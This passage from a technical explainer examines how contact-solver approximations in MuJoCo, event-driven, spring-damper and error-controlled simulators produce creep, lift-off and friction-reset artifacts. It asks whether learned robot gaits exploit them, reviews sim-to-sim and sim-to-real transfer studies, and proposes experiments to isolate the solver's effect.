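If R is constant, it factors out of the average. A robot that keeps its speed on level ground needs no average friction force, so the average of f_t is zero. The mean creep speed is therefore also zero, and the foot creeps as far backward as forward. This holds for any shape of push, so even the slow push and quick return that drive a stick-slip motor gain nothing.

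The result changes if R varies in step with the push. MuJoCo users can let the impedance rise with penetration to imitate a soft layer that stiffens as it compresses. A heavily loaded foot sinks deeper and creeps less. If the leg pushes the foot forward while the load is light and backward while it is heavy, the foot creeps farther forward than backward, and the body moves forward with it.

For the 1 kg block, let the push alternate between 4 N forward and 4 N backward, and let the impedance alternate between 0.90 and 0.95:

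| Half of the cycle | Load | Impedance | Contribution to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push forward | Light | 0.90 | 4.4 mm/s forward |
| Push backward | Heavy | 0.95 | 2.1 mm/s backward |

The mean speed is half the difference, about 1.2 mm/s, which is about 170 times slower than the two-step gait. It does not depend on how fast the block shakes, as long as the load stays at or above 8 N, the minimum for friction to hold 4 N at μ = 0.5. With ordinary settings, a creep ratchet can therefore explain a slow drift but not a fast glide, though softer settings would speed it up.

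R could vary with the robot's pose as well as with the load. MuJoCo scales R by an estimate of how easily a push moves the contact point, which by default it makes once, for the robot's initial pose. An optional setting, *diagexact*, computes the value exactly at the current pose. This makes the softness more accurate, but it also lets R change as a leg bends and straightens. A foot could then ratchet under constant load if the leg pushed forward in one pose and backward in another.

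### A plate that slipped while a robot walked

*BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how walking disturbs a robot's supposedly firm grip. The paper introduces household tasks for a Unitree G1 humanoid, simulated in MuJoCo with 1-millisecond physics steps. In early runs, plates slowly rotated in the gripper while the robot carried them. The robot's footfalls shook its whole body, with force peaks 3.45 times a second in one replayed run.

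The researchers traced the rotation to torsional friction at the finger pads, which resists twisting about the line perpendicular to the contact. They then measured slip over 6 seconds of transport in a reduced model, with the disturbance from walking tripled, and changed the settings in two stages.

| Finger-pad settings | Slip in 6 seconds |
|---|---|
| Original, with torsional friction of 0.01 | 0.745 mm |
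| Torsional friction raised to 0.05 | 0.002 mm |
| The plate's own stiffer contact settings applied as well | 0.000 mm |

The stiffer settings had a time constant of 4 milliseconds and an impedance between 0.95 and 0.99. These settings had been on the plate from the start, but MuJoCo had used the pads' default values because the pads had a higher contact priority.

The first change removed 99.7 percent of the slip. Torsional friction mainly sets the twisting load at which the grip slips, so most of the 0.745 mm was probably slip beyond that limit rather than creep. The last 0.002 mm fits creep better, since it disappeared when the contact became stiffer. The torsional coefficient is the diameter of the contact patch under the interpretation in MuJoCo's documentation, so the first change is equivalent to widening the patch from 1 to 5 centimetres.

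The experiment shows that regular shaking can shift a gripped object, and that the distance depends on the contact settings. But no controller had the goal of moving the plate, and the original slip averaged only 0.12 mm/s even with the amplified disturbance.

### MuJoCo's friction settings

Engineers who see a foot creep in MuJoCo can change several settings besides the friction coefficient.

The *cone type* selects either a round (elliptic) friction cone or a pyramid, which has four edges for an ordinary contact. The two shapes soften a contact differently however closely they match, so with soft contacts, adding edges to the pyramid does not make it behave increasingly like the round cone. In earlier versions of MuJoCo, the difference was large enough to make delicate grasping difficult with the pyramid. MuJoCo's documentation calls the round cone more principled, though it is slower for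 some models.

The setting *impratio* is the ratio of friction impedance to normal contact impedance. Values above 1 make friction stiffer without raising μ. *Impratio* works best with the round cone, since each edge of the pyramid mixes sideways and normal force.

*Noslip* is an extra pass after the main solver that recomputes the friction forces with R set to zero, which suppresses creep. With this pass, the simulator no longer solves a single well-defined optimization problem, and models with many interacting contacts can occasionally become unstable.

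The effects in the table follow from the equations above, for a round cone.

| Change | Effect on creep | Effect on lift-off |
|---|---|---|
| Raise impratio from 1 to 10 | About ten times slower | Almost none |
| Turn on noslip | Suppressed | Remains, because the pass leaves the normal forces alone |
| Halve the contact's time constant | Half as fast | Half the height |
| Raise the impedance from 0.90 to 0.99 | About eleven times slower | Almost none |
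| Halve the time step | Almost none | Almost none |

None of these settings restores the missing correction, so the solver still pushes a sliding foot upward under all of them. Removing lift-off altogether requires a solver for the exact law.

### The case for soft contact

MuJoCo's developers regard the exact law and the convex one as approximations of reality, each with its own strengths. They concede that with a convex solver, a contact can have an upward velocity and an upward force at the same time, friction may not brake a slide as strongly as it should, and slip cannot begin without some vertical motion. They call these effects "numerically small yet undesirable".

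Their main argument is that such effects are errors only if contact is perfectly hard, and robot feet and fingertips usually have soft surfaces. When soft material pushes a foot back out, the force and the velocity both point upward. An object resting in a soft surface should also rise a little when pushed sideways. On this view, the departures from the exact law make soft contacts more realistic.

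The argument is strongest for lift-off in MuJoCo, where a zero margin limits the push to the depth of the dent. It is weaker for the basic convex law. A rubber foot that the robot's weight compresses by 0.5 millimetres can rise by about that much as it springs back. With h = 5 milliseconds and μ = 0.5, the basic law lifts a foot higher than that once it slides faster than 0.2 m/s, and the height keeps growing with speed.

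Material softness is also a poor justification for creep. Le Lidec and colleagues give compliance the same mathematical form as regularization, but they apply it only in the normal direction, where it makes a loaded foot sink. Real rubber also gives way sideways, but under a steady load it shifts a short distance and then stops, while a regularized contact keeps moving.

Another difficulty with a fast-shaking foot is that MuJoCo treats every object as having regained its shape before the next contact. Its developers give the example of a finger that pushes into soft material, pulls back faster than the material recovers, and pushes again. In reality, the second push meets a surface that is still dented. MuJoCo does not model this, or a related effect in slip. The simplification is reasonable for a walking foot, which stays in the air for a large fraction of a second, but less so for a chattering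 foot, which may return after a few milliseconds.

Soft contacts in MuJoCo do not delay changes in load the way real rubber does, because the solver accounts for the leg's push when it computes the contact force. For a single block with an impedance of 0.9, 90 percent of a sudden extra push reaches the floor in the same time step. The two-step gait would therefore still work in MuJoCo, with slightly weaker loading.

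### Has any learned gait used lift-off or creep?

No researcher is known to have traced a learned gait to lift-off or creep. Beker and colleagues warn that these artifacts make convex solvers less suitable where physical fidelity matters, such as in grasping and handling objects, but they do not connect the artifacts to gaits. The finger-pad slip in *BiGym 2.0* was a modelling fault that the researchers noticed and fixed, and no policy had learned to use it.

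The MuJoCo humanoid that glides while its joints oscillate is the obvious candidate for a gait that exploits these solvers. Creep alone probably doesn't explain the glide, because with ordinary settings it moves a foot by millimetres per second. Lift-off could help by reducing the load on the feet whenever they skid, but ordinary vibration can do the same, and too little is published about this gait to distinguish the two effects.

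Anyone with such a policy could test it without retraining. If the glide disappears when noslip is on, creep was moving the body. If the glide continues with noslip on but changes when the contact's time constant is shorter, lift-off becomes more likely, though an ordinary gait tuned to a springy floor could react the same way. The foot's vertical acceleration would distinguish the two, since lift-off would push the foot upward in proportion to its slip speed, whichever direction it slides. MuJoCo can also compare its computed forces with an independent inverse calculation at every step, which would show whether the solver had stopped too early.

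## Do event-driven and spring-damper methods remove the opportunity?

The solvers described so far compute the state of each contact once per time step. Two other families of methods approximate contact in continuous time. Event-driven simulation finds when a foot lands, lifts off, sticks or slips. Spring-damper contact makes the force change smoothly with the foot's position and speed. Both can remove errors caused by the size of the time step, but they have their own thresholds and tolerances, and neither prevents a controller from making the body vibrate at the control rate.

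### Stopping at each change of contact

Baraff (1997), in *Physically Based Modeling*, describes the event-driven loop for collisions. Stick-slip changes fit into the same loop:

1. The program integrates the motion forward while every contact keeps its current state.
2. It checks whether a contact condition has failed. A foot may have sunk into the floor, a normal force may have dropped to zero, friction may have reached its limit, or a sliding foot may have stopped.
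3. If so, it narrows down the time of the change and returns to that moment.
4. It applies the contact law, such as an impact law for a landing foot.
5. It restarts the integration from there.

A foot that simply rests on the floor needs no restarts, because its contact force is one more force in the equations of motion.

Event-driven methods correct the two timing errors in the first examples. A block responds to a push that lasts only part of a step, and friction does not act on a foot until the foot lands. The motion has no fixed step for a gait to synchronize with.

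That holds only if the program detects every event. A program that checks for penetration only at the end of each attempted step can miss a foot that dips into the floor and comes out again within the step. In principle, a foot could then return through the floor without friction, and a gait's timing could match the attempted step to exploit this. Checking the foot's whole path prevents the problem.

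The remaining timing error is tiny. If the program locates each event to within a microsecond and a foot slides at 0.5 m/s, the foot's position is off by at most half a micrometre per event. Even a thousand such errors a second, all in the same direction, would make the foot drift by only 0.5 mm/s.

The two-step gait survives, however, because an event-driven simulator with rigid contact would follow each of the controller's changes of load exactly.

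### Infinitely many impacts

A bouncing ball can bring an event-driven simulation to a halt. Suppose the ball leaves the floor at speed v, and each later impact returns a fraction e of the landing speed. The first flight lasts 2v/g, and each flight after that is shorter by the factor e. The total time is

2v/g × (1 + e + e² + …) = 2v / (g (1 − e))

For v = 1 m/s and e = 0.8, the ball bounces infinitely many times before coming to rest after 1.02 seconds, so a program that handles every impact never gets past that time. The 25th flight is the first to last less than a millisecond, and the 56th is the first to last less than a microsecond.

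The usual remedy is a speed threshold. If the ball lands more slowly than this, the program cancels the bounce and treats the contact as resting, which removes a little energy from the motion and adds none.

A vibrating gait could still exploit the threshold itself. With a threshold of 1 cm/s, a foot that lands slightly faster can bounce and escape friction for up to 2 milliseconds, while one that lands slightly slower stays in contact with the ground. The bounce is only about 5 micrometres high, too small to see. Running the same controller with a different threshold would show whether its gait depends on the threshold.

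### Resting contact as many tiny collisions

In their 1995 impulse-based simulation, Mirtich and Canny handled all contact as collisions, so a block resting on a slope makes a rapid series of very small bounces. Guendelman, Bridson and Fedkiw explain in *Nonconvex Rigid Bodies with Stacking* that the block spends part of its time in the air, where friction can't hold it, and so slides down a slope on which it should stay put.

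The drift is easy to calculate. Suppose the block bounces off a slope of angle α at speed w, measured perpendicular to the surface, and loses no speed in that direction. During each flight, gravity adds 2w tan α to its downhill speed. If each collision then cancels the downhill motion completely, the block still drifts at an average of

drift speed = w tan α

On a 20-degree slope with w = 1 cm/s, that is 3.6 mm/s. More friction does not help, because the drift happens between collisions.

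Mirtich and Canny fixed this with a special rule for very gentle impacts, which they called microcollisions. A microcollision reverses the block's velocity instead of cancelling it, provided that the required impulse lies inside the friction cone. The block then leaves each impact moving uphill at w tan α, slows, and lands where it started. The reversal takes a friction impulse of 2mw tan α and a normal impulse of 2mw, so the impulse lies inside the cone when tan α is at most μ, which is also Coulomb's condition for a block to rest on a slope.

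The program needs a speed threshold to decide which impacts count as gentle. One version used the speed that an object would gain by falling from rest through the thin layer in which the program registers contact, which is 4.4 cm/s for a layer 0.1 mm thick. A chattering foot could easily land more slowly than that. The program would then treat the impact as a microcollision and return all of its energy, although a real rubber foot would lose some, so gentle tapping would take the robot less effort than it should.

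In 2003, Guendelman and colleagues removed the sliding without any threshold by reordering the operations within a fixed time step. The usual order is to update velocities and positions, then handle collisions, then resting contact. With that order, gravity gives a resting block a little downward speed, the collision stage treats this as an impact and bounces the block, and the contact stage does nothing because the block is already moving away.

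The method handles collisions first, then updates velocities, resolves resting contact, and updates positions. A resting block has zero velocity when the program checks for collisions, so it doesn't bounce. The velocity update then adds downward speed from gravity, and the contact stage cancels it before the block moves.

They tested both orders on a block that should slide down a slope and come to rest. They made impacts perfectly elastic, so the block rebounded as fast as it landed. With the usual order it bounced down the slope, while with the new order its motion was indistinguishable from theory. They concede that perfectly elastic impacts exaggerate the difference, and that so does their choice not to rewind the simulation to the moment of impact, which would be impractical for their stacks of up to 1,000 objects.

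The new order would not stop every exploit. The program still checks for contact at the position it predicts for the end of the step, so a falling foot receives its impulse slightly before it lands.

### When rigid friction has no solution, or two

Finding the exact moment of a contact change does not help if the contact law gives no clear answer at that moment. Champneys and Várkonyi (2016), in *The Painlevé paradox in contact mechanics*, review the standard example, a rigid rod whose lower end slides along the floor. If the floor pushes up with force N, the vertical acceleration of the tip is

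acceleration = b + p N

Here b is the acceleration without contact, and p measures how strongly a push moves the tip upward. Normally p is positive, but friction grows with N. When the tip slides ahead of the rod's centre of mass, friction turns the rod so that the tip digs into the floor. With enough friction, p becomes negative.

If b is also negative, the tip falls into the floor without a push, and any push drives it in faster, so no force satisfies the contact law. If b is positive, the law allows the tip either to lift off or to stay on the floor with N = −b/p.

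For a rod at angle θ to the floor, p is negative when

μ > (r² + ℓ² cos² θ) / (ℓ² sin θ cos θ)

where ℓ is the distance from the tip to the centre of mass and r is the radius of gyration, which measures how far the mass spreads from its centre. A uniform rod needs μ above 4/3, more than most materials provide, though rubber on rubber may reach 2.

Concentrating the mass lowers the limit. For μ = 0.5, the formula gives a negative p in some poses when r is below about 0.24 ℓ. A robot with a heavy, compact trunk could meet this condition if it held its legs stiff and leaned about 13 degrees from the vertical with its foot sliding ahead of it.

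An event-driven program needs an extra rule for such moments. One option is an "impact without collision", in which a sudden impulse stops the slip and throws the tip off the floor, even though the tip was not moving into it. Champneys and Várkonyi show that treating rigid contact as the limit of an ever stiffer spring settles most cases. Two remain ambiguous, the dynamic jam, in which b and p reach zero together, and reverse chatter, in which bounces grow out of nothing, the reverse of a ball settling to rest.

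A controller might be able to use either one to start hopping without a matching command. But real objects also hop this way. A piece of chalk pushed across a blackboard judders, lifting off and striking the board in every cycle, and robot arms can do the same. So a juddering foot in a simulator is not necessarily an exploit, although a rigid model may get the rhythm wrong.

### Smoothed friction

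Spring-damper models avoid these dead ends by giving the contact force a definite value for every position and velocity. For friction, Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, start from a smooth curve in place of Coulomb's abrupt switch:

f_t = −μ f_n × v / √(v² + v_s²)

The foot slides at velocity v, and v_s is a small speed called the slip tolerance. Friction is close to Coulomb's limit when the foot slides much faster than v_s, but proportional to speed, as in a thick liquid, when it slides much slower.

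A foot therefore creeps under any sideways load, as it does in the regularized convex solvers. The 1 kg block with a 4 N push creeps at 1.4 v_s, which is 0.14 mm/s at CENIC's default tolerance of 0.1 mm/s. Kurtz and Castro give much larger defaults for other programs, with 1 cm/s for the biomechanics simulator Simbody and 10 cm/s for Hyfydy and the engineering package Adams.

A tolerance of 10 cm/s can also slow a legitimate vibrating gait. The earlier stick-slip stroke, with its slow push and quick return, moves a heavy body at 2 cm/s under Coulomb friction, but at 0.4 cm/s with the smooth curve and v_s = 10 cm/s. The two-step gait loses no speed because its feet carry no load on the way back.

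With a smaller tolerance, the time step matters again. Drake's documentation page *Continuous Models for Simulation* warns that fixed-step integrators can miss changes between stick and slip when the tolerance is below about 1 mm/s. They can also become unstable when the floor is stiff, a weakness similar to the one VoxCad's soft robots exploited.

### Tapping resets the friction spring

Some models add a sideways spring to hold a foot still without creep. The spring attaches where the foot first touches the ground, and friction grows as the foot moves away from that point. When friction reaches Coulomb's limit, the attachment point starts to slide with the foot.

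Schuderer, Rill and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Modeling from a Practical Point of View*, compared smoothed friction with spring-based models in three engineering packages. They pushed a mass three times with 80 percent of the force needed to move it. The mass drifted with smoothed friction. With the spring-based models it shifted by about 5 micrometres in Adams and RecurDyn and 0.05 micrometres in Simpack, but did not drift.

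The friction spring lasts only as long as the contact. *Microscopic origin of granular ratcheting* (McNamara, García-Rojo and Herrmann, 2007) describes a widely used version for simulated grains, in which nothing carries over from the earlier contact when two particles separate and touch again. A foot that taps the floor therefore starts each touch with an unstretched spring and no friction.

Suppose a foot carries 10 N during each touch, μ is 0.5 and the spring's stiffness is 20,000 N/m. Coulomb friction would resist sliding with 5 N, and the spring must stretch 0.25 millimetres to reach that force. If the foot moves forward at 0.1 m/s and each touch lasts 1 millisecond, the spring stretches only 0.1 millimetres before the foot lifts. The drag rises from zero to 2 N and averages 1 N, a fifth of the correct value.

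The robot could tap its foot on the forward stroke and keep it on the ground on the backward stroke. The foot would then meet little friction on the forward stroke, even though it still bears weight during each touch. No published gait is known to work this way.

Part of this advantage is real, since a rubber foot also springs back when it leaves the floor. But rubber takes time to recover, while the simulated spring resets after any loss of contact, however brief. A stiffer spring would reveal the exploit, because the average drag in the example rises to 4.4 N at ten times the stiffness.

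In some packages, the spring can also reset without lift-off. Schuderer and colleagues found that Simpack by default sets the spring to zero whenever a sliding body comes to rest, so friction briefly vanishes and must build up again. A shaking foot would trigger this reset at every reversal but gain almost nothing, because at the default stiffness in their test, the spring recovers its full force within 0.06 micrometres of movement.

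### A ratchet that needs no lift-off

McNamara and colleagues also found that the sideways spring caused a slow drift while the particles stayed in contact and did not slip. When they repeatedly squeezed a simulated box of disks, the packing deformed slightly further with each cycle.

The cause is geometric. Imagine one disk pressed against a fixed one. The upper disk sinks in slightly, moves sideways around the lower one, rises, and moves back to where it started. Its outward path lies closer to the lower disk's centre than its return path, so it is shorter. The spring adds up these distances and ends the cycle with a different length, although the disk is back in place. The error per cycle is

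change in spring length = enclosed area / (r₁ + r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the radii and the enclosed area is the area inside the disk's path.

The error disappears on a flat floor, where r₂ is infinite, but not on a rounded bump. If the foot and bump both have a radius of 2 centimetres, a path that encloses half a square millimetre changes the spring by 0.0125 millimetres. At 100 cycles a second, this could move the foot at up to 1.25 mm/s.

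The drift per cycle stays about the same however slowly the cycle runs, so faster shaking causes faster drift. The drift per cycle also does not depend on the time step, so shortening the step would not reveal a gait that used the drift. Of 100 packings of 16 disks, 71 drifted. When McNamara and colleagues instead calculated the spring's length directly from the disks' positions and angles, none drifted.

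### Letting the error set the time step

A simulator can also solve spring-damper equations with a variable step. An error-controlled integrator calculates each step in two ways, compares the results, and shortens the step if they differ too much. It doesn't need a list of contact events, because a sudden change in force makes the two results differ widely.

Standard integrators of this type become very slow when contacts are nearly rigid. CENIC avoids much of this by solving a convex problem at each step. It calculates the motion once with a full step and once with two half steps. If the positions differ by less than the accuracy that the user requests, it keeps the result from the half steps. Otherwise it tries again with a step of

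new step = old step × √(requested accuracy / error)

CENIC takes the friction limit from the normal force at the start of the step, which keeps the problem convex without making sliding feet hover. With fixed steps, this is the same kind of delay that reversed the two-step gait in an earlier example. Error control is supposed to detect it by comparing a full step with two half steps, because the delay is half as long in the half steps and the results differ.

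Kurtz and Castro tested CENIC on a recording of a robot that drops utensils into a thin-walled bin and empties the bin onto a wire dish rack. When the steps were too long, objects rattled or passed through each other.

| Method | Setting | Speed relative to real time | Visible artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | 2 ms | 43% | Yes |
| Fixed step | 1 ms | 21% | No |
| Error control | accuracy 10⁻² | 463% | Yes |
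| Error control | accuracy 10⁻³ | 342% | No |
| Error control | accuracy 10⁻⁴ | 132% | No |

Error control ran about 16 times faster than the fixed step that gave a similarly clean result, because it took short steps only during difficult collisions. In another test, where 20 hard objects fell into a box, CENIC was the only error-controlled method that ran faster than real time.

An accuracy of 10⁻³ may still be too loose for a chattering gait. Kurtz and Castro suggest treating the accuracy roughly as a length and setting it slightly below the size of the smallest feature that matters. In metres, 10⁻³ allows an error of about a millimetre in each integration step. The two-step gait sweeps its feet by 1 millimetre and bobs by about a tenth of that, so the integrator could accept a step with an error as large as the foot sweep. The error measure also ignores velocities.

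Tighter accuracy settings are practical for a short test. Simulating the 20 falling objects for ten seconds took 0.65 seconds of computation at an accuracy of 10⁻³ and 2.69 seconds at 10⁻⁵. However, for a box on a shaking conveyor belt, with static friction twice as high as sliding friction, only an accuracy of 10⁻⁸ captured the abrupt change from sliding to sticking.

### Why robot learning keeps the fixed step

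Speed on a single scene is no longer a decisive reason to use fixed steps. Kurtz and Castro simulated dropping the four-legged robot Spot on the ground and found that CENIC, which varies its step size, ran about as fast as MuJoCo, Isaac Sim, Genesis and Drake.

Training is different because it simulates thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor. With a fixed step, every robot takes a similar amount of computation, and they all advance at the same pace. With variable steps, robots whose contacts are easy to simulate may have to wait for the one whose contacts are hardest. So far, Kurtz and Castro have run CENIC only on a single processor thread, where its speed fluctuates as contacts change. They leave policy learning to future work.

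Event-driven simulation has a similar problem, and chattering makes it worse. A four-legged robot trotting at two cycles per second produces 16 landings and lift-offs per second. If all four feet chatter at 100 Hz, it produces 800 per second. The simulation would slow down noticeably, which might alert the engineer, but the slowdown wouldn't reduce the policy's reward.

More precise timing also does not guarantee more realistic contact. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with 550 recorded tosses of a real acrylic cube. Shortening the time step below about 0.7 milliseconds did not improve any simulator's predictions. Beker and colleagues likewise consider fixed-step methods often accurate enough for simulation and control. Drake offers continuous simulation with error control, but its *Discrete Models for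 Simulation* describes the fixed-step mode as preferred for its speed and robustness.

The drawbacks matter less after training. Replaying a finished policy for ten seconds involves only one robot, so an engineer can use a small error tolerance even if chattering slows the simulation.

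## Do policies survive a change of contact solver or a real floor?

Engineers often run a finished policy in a second simulator before risking a real robot. If a gait depends on the contact errors of the engine it was trained in, it should slow down, fall or change direction when another engine computes the forces. In recent tests, ordinary walking gaits mostly survive the change. But most of these tests replace the whole engine, so when a gait changes, the contact solver is only one of several possible causes.

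### A quadruped that shook in Isaac Gym and slid in MuJoCo

The most detailed comparison is in *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which used a four-legged Unitree B1 with an arm on its back. The policy learned to control the legs in Isaac Gym, an older simulator built on PhysX, and ran unchanged in MuJoCo with 5-millisecond time steps. In both simulators, the robot followed the same 23-second series of commands to walk forward, walk backward and turn, with the arm held low, in the middle or high.

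The table gives the root-mean-square difference between commanded and actual velocity, first for forward motion (m/s) and then for turning (rad/s).

| Arm position | Isaac Gym | MuJoCo, default friction | MuJoCo, impratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.144 / 0.231 | 0.113 / 0.123 | 0.118 / 0.120 |
| Middle | 0.144 / 0.118 | 0.123 / 0.118 | 0.109 / 0.110 |
| High | 0.163 / 0.114 | 0.123 / 0.122 | 0.112 / 0.118 |

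With the arm low, the robot in Isaac Gym kept twisting rapidly from side to side. Even when told to stand still, it had a turning error of 0.30 rad/s, compared with 0.05 rad/s in the other two poses. In MuJoCo the twisting disappeared, but the feet slid while the robot stood.

Liu and colleagues blame the twisting on PhysX's hard corrective impulses and the sliding on MuJoCo's softened contact. They tested only the second explanation, and found that raising the *impratio* setting, which stiffens friction, almost stopped the sliding. They do not report how fast the robot twisted, so it is unclear whether the twisting was close to the control or time-step rate.

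The twisting does not look like an exploit. A policy that exploited an error in PhysX should perform best in PhysX, but this one followed forward commands less accurately there in every pose. Raising *impratio* to 100 should slow creep about a hundredfold, but it changed the average forward error by no more than 0.014 m/s, so the robot was not relying on creep to walk.

On the real robot, the low arm caused no persistent oscillation, but the body shook when the arm was high. In Isaac Gym, the robot had been steadier with the arm high than with it low.

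### Failures that have nothing to do with the ground

An older study shows that a failed transfer can reveal little about contact. In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained policies for the same tasks in different engines, with 100 random seeds for each combination, and tested each policy in the other engines. One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The table shows average scores out of 200 for the learning algorithm PPO. The OpenAI Gym version uses hand-written equations of motion instead of a physics engine.

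| Trained in | Tested in Bullet | Tested in OpenAI Gym | Tested in ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 195 | 26 | 13 |
| OpenAI Gym | 18 | 193 | 76 |
| ODE | 23 | 118 | 195 |

The cart task involves no contact with the ground, yet most transfers failed badly. The results for walking robots are even harder to interpret. A four-legged "ant" trained in Bullet with the TD3 algorithm scored 2,012 there and −1,407 in MuJoCo, but Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro note that many of its inputs in Bullet were dummy values. The half-cheetah scored below zero on average even in the engine it was trained in, so it had little skill to lose when transferred.

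Later work has identified specific causes of this kind:

- **Motor inertia.** Isaac Gym by default gives the spinning parts of the motors no inertia. According to *SKooP* (2026), a legged robot's policy failed in MuJoCo with that setting. With an inertia of 0.005 kg·m², none of the reported runs failed, though the robot still followed turning commands less accurately than in Isaac Gym.
- **Joint order.** Two engines may list the joints of the same robot in a different order, as Isaac Lab's *Sim-to-Sim Policy Transfer* warns. Without a correction, the knee could receive the hip's command.
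- **The structure of the model.** Tsounis, Maloisel and colleagues (2026), in *Kamino*, replayed one fixed gait on DR Legs, a two-legged robot whose leg linkages form closed loops. MuJoCo Warp has to describe such a robot as a branching tree plus extra constraints. The robot walked when the tree started at the pelvis and fell when it started at the left foot, with the same commands and the same contact solver.

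Errors in simulated contact force can come from outside the contact model. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared a four-legged robot with its simulation. Adding motor inertia and damping that the simulation had left out reduced the error in foot contact force by 65 percent when the robot pitched its body in place. When they also added the missing inertia of the leg linkages, the gap between simulated and real walking in a circle fell from 17.3 to 9.9 percent.

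### Transfers between newer engines

Newton, a physics engine that offers several solvers through one interface, has made such transfers easier. Isaac Lab's *Newton Backend* reports that its developers moved learned policies between PhysX and Newton in both directions, and that a policy trained in Newton walked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. Newton's main solver in Isaac Lab is MuJoCo Warp, so these policies moved between an iterative solver and a convex one. The developers give no speeds or errors, and the supported walking tasks use flat ground, where solvers tend to give similar results.

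Isaac Lab's *Physics Backends* explains that users select PhysX or Newton in the configuration, so the name "Isaac Lab" alone no longer identifies the contact solver. A transfer reported as "from Isaac Lab to MuJoCo" could therefore be a change of solver family or a move between two versions of MuJoCo.

Contact settings tuned in one simulator do not always work in another either. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) replayed a recorded grasp of a sponge and searched 120 combinations of contact settings in MuJoCo. The best combination reduced the error in the sponge's position from 35 to 21 mm. The same settings reduced it from 60 to 22 mm in MuJoCo Warp but increased it in PhysX. PhysX has no exact equivalent of MuJoCo's softness settings, although *Genie Sim Benchmark* cautions that this may not be the only cause.

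A policy may also transfer successfully without performing the difficult part of the task. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) moved a mug-grasping policy from PhysX to Newton. The policy controlled the approach and when the gripper closed, but a standard routine performed the lift.

The study closest to chattering, *PhySA* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026), measured how smoothly a simulated humanoid moves. Its reward lowered average joint acceleration in MuJoCo by 26 to 32 percent compared with three other training methods. Against the most similar method, the reduction was 59.5 percent in a single run but only 7.2 percent, and not statistically significant, over three seeds. In Isaac Lab the advantage was about 2 percent, within the noise.

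Fu and colleagues describe this as a transfer of the policy. But they also tried multiplying the smoothness term in the reward by 50 to 60, which has an effect only if they retrained, so they may have compared new policies. They suspect the time step caused the difference, because joint acceleration rose almost fivefold when they retrained in MuJoCo with a single 16.7-millisecond step instead of several short ones. So joint acceleration is a poor way to compare shaking across engines unless the time steps match.

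### Changing only the contact model

The Solo-12 experiment by Le Lidec and colleagues avoids most of these problems because they wrote all their contact solvers for one program, which used the same robot dynamics and collision detection throughout. The choice of solver affected the robot's speed only on bumpy, slippery ground, where the convex model and the RaiSim method departed from the exact law at the sliding feet.

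The controller used model predictive control rather than a learned policy. It repeatedly planned the next stretch of motion from the robot's current state, so it could correct for contact errors as they occurred. Because it was not trained by trial and error in any of the solvers, it could not have learned to exploit their weaknesses.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and their simulators, concludes from this experiment that locomotion is forgiving. A walking robot makes a few contacts with ground far heavier than itself, while a hand holds a light object through many contacts, all close to slipping. A robot with a chattering gait also moves on heavy ground, but its contacts change state every few milliseconds, so the survey's conclusion may not apply to it.

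### What a real floor tests

Real measurements can show which simulator is more accurate, at least for simple motions. Acosta and colleagues tuned friction, stiffness and damping separately in each simulator to match the recorded motion of their cube tosses as closely as possible. In this test, Drake used spring-damper contact and smoothed friction.

| Simulator | Average position error (percent of cube width) | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
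|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9 | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 | 21.7° | 0.22 |

A tilt test on the real cube gave a friction coefficient μ of 0.18. The same μ can evidently produce different sliding in different engines, so a policy moved to another engine with its original μ may in effect be running on a different floor.

Acosta and colleagues also simulated 22 landings of the two-legged robot Cassie in Drake and MuJoCo. They applied the motor torques recorded on the real robot and compared the simulated and real motion during the 50 milliseconds around each impact. Both simulators reproduced the overall motion well, but Cassie's feet never slipped, so the test provides almost no evidence about sliding friction.

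Cassie's landings are a reason for caution about vibrating gaits. Its rubber pads and other flexible parts made impacts take tens of milliseconds to settle, long enough for a gait that loads and unloads its feet at 100 Hz to complete at least two cycles. Impacts would settle faster on a smaller robot with harder feet, but a simulator that fully loads a foot within one 5-millisecond step could still be loading it much too quickly.

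Small robots are more relevant because Bolt and Solo were also light. In *Around the World*, Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026) trained a policy for MiNI-Q, a 270 g quadruped whose lower legs weigh about 1 g each. The policy ran 50 times a second and was trained in Isaac Gym with 2-millisecond steps. It then ran in Isaac Lab with the same step length, in MuJoCo with 1-millisecond steps, and on the physical robot. The physical robot trotted with a forward-speed error of 0.037 m/s at a commanded speed of 0.15 m/s.

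The same policy also walked on fibreboard, polycarbonate, artificial turf and rubber with four foot shapes, three of them not used in training. The error ranged from 0.041 m/s for round feet on fibreboard to 0.136 m/s for spiked feet on turf, where the spikes caught in the fibres. This is strong evidence that the trot does not depend on one solver or one kind of contact. But the reward penalized sliding feet and abrupt changes of command, so training gave the policy little incentive to chatter.

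If a chattering gait failed on a real floor, the motors might be the cause. Hong and colleagues measured a 3-millisecond delay between a command and the motor's response. That is less than 1 percent of a cycle in a trot at two cycles per second, but almost a third of a cycle at 100 cycles per second. At that rate, a policy that reacts to each landing would push too late.

### The experiment that would isolate the solver

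A conclusive test would change how the simulator computes contact impulses and nothing else. The robot model, joint controller, collision detection, integrator, time step, control step and μ would all stay the same, as would the starting states. Repeating the run with a smaller time step is a separate test. The experiment has four parts:

1. **Choose two policies for the same robot.** One has the suspected chattering gait, and the other walks normally. If both change equally under a new solver, the change is not specific to chattering.
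2. **Compare single steps.** Record the robot's state at every time step in the original simulator, give each state to every solver, and compare the resulting impulses. Errors cannot accumulate because every step starts from the same state.
3. **Let the policies run.** Each policy controls the robot for perhaps 30 seconds in every solver, from several starting states.
4. **Train in each solver and test in all of them.** An exploit should work best in the solver that trained it. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro arranged their tests this way, but with whole engines.

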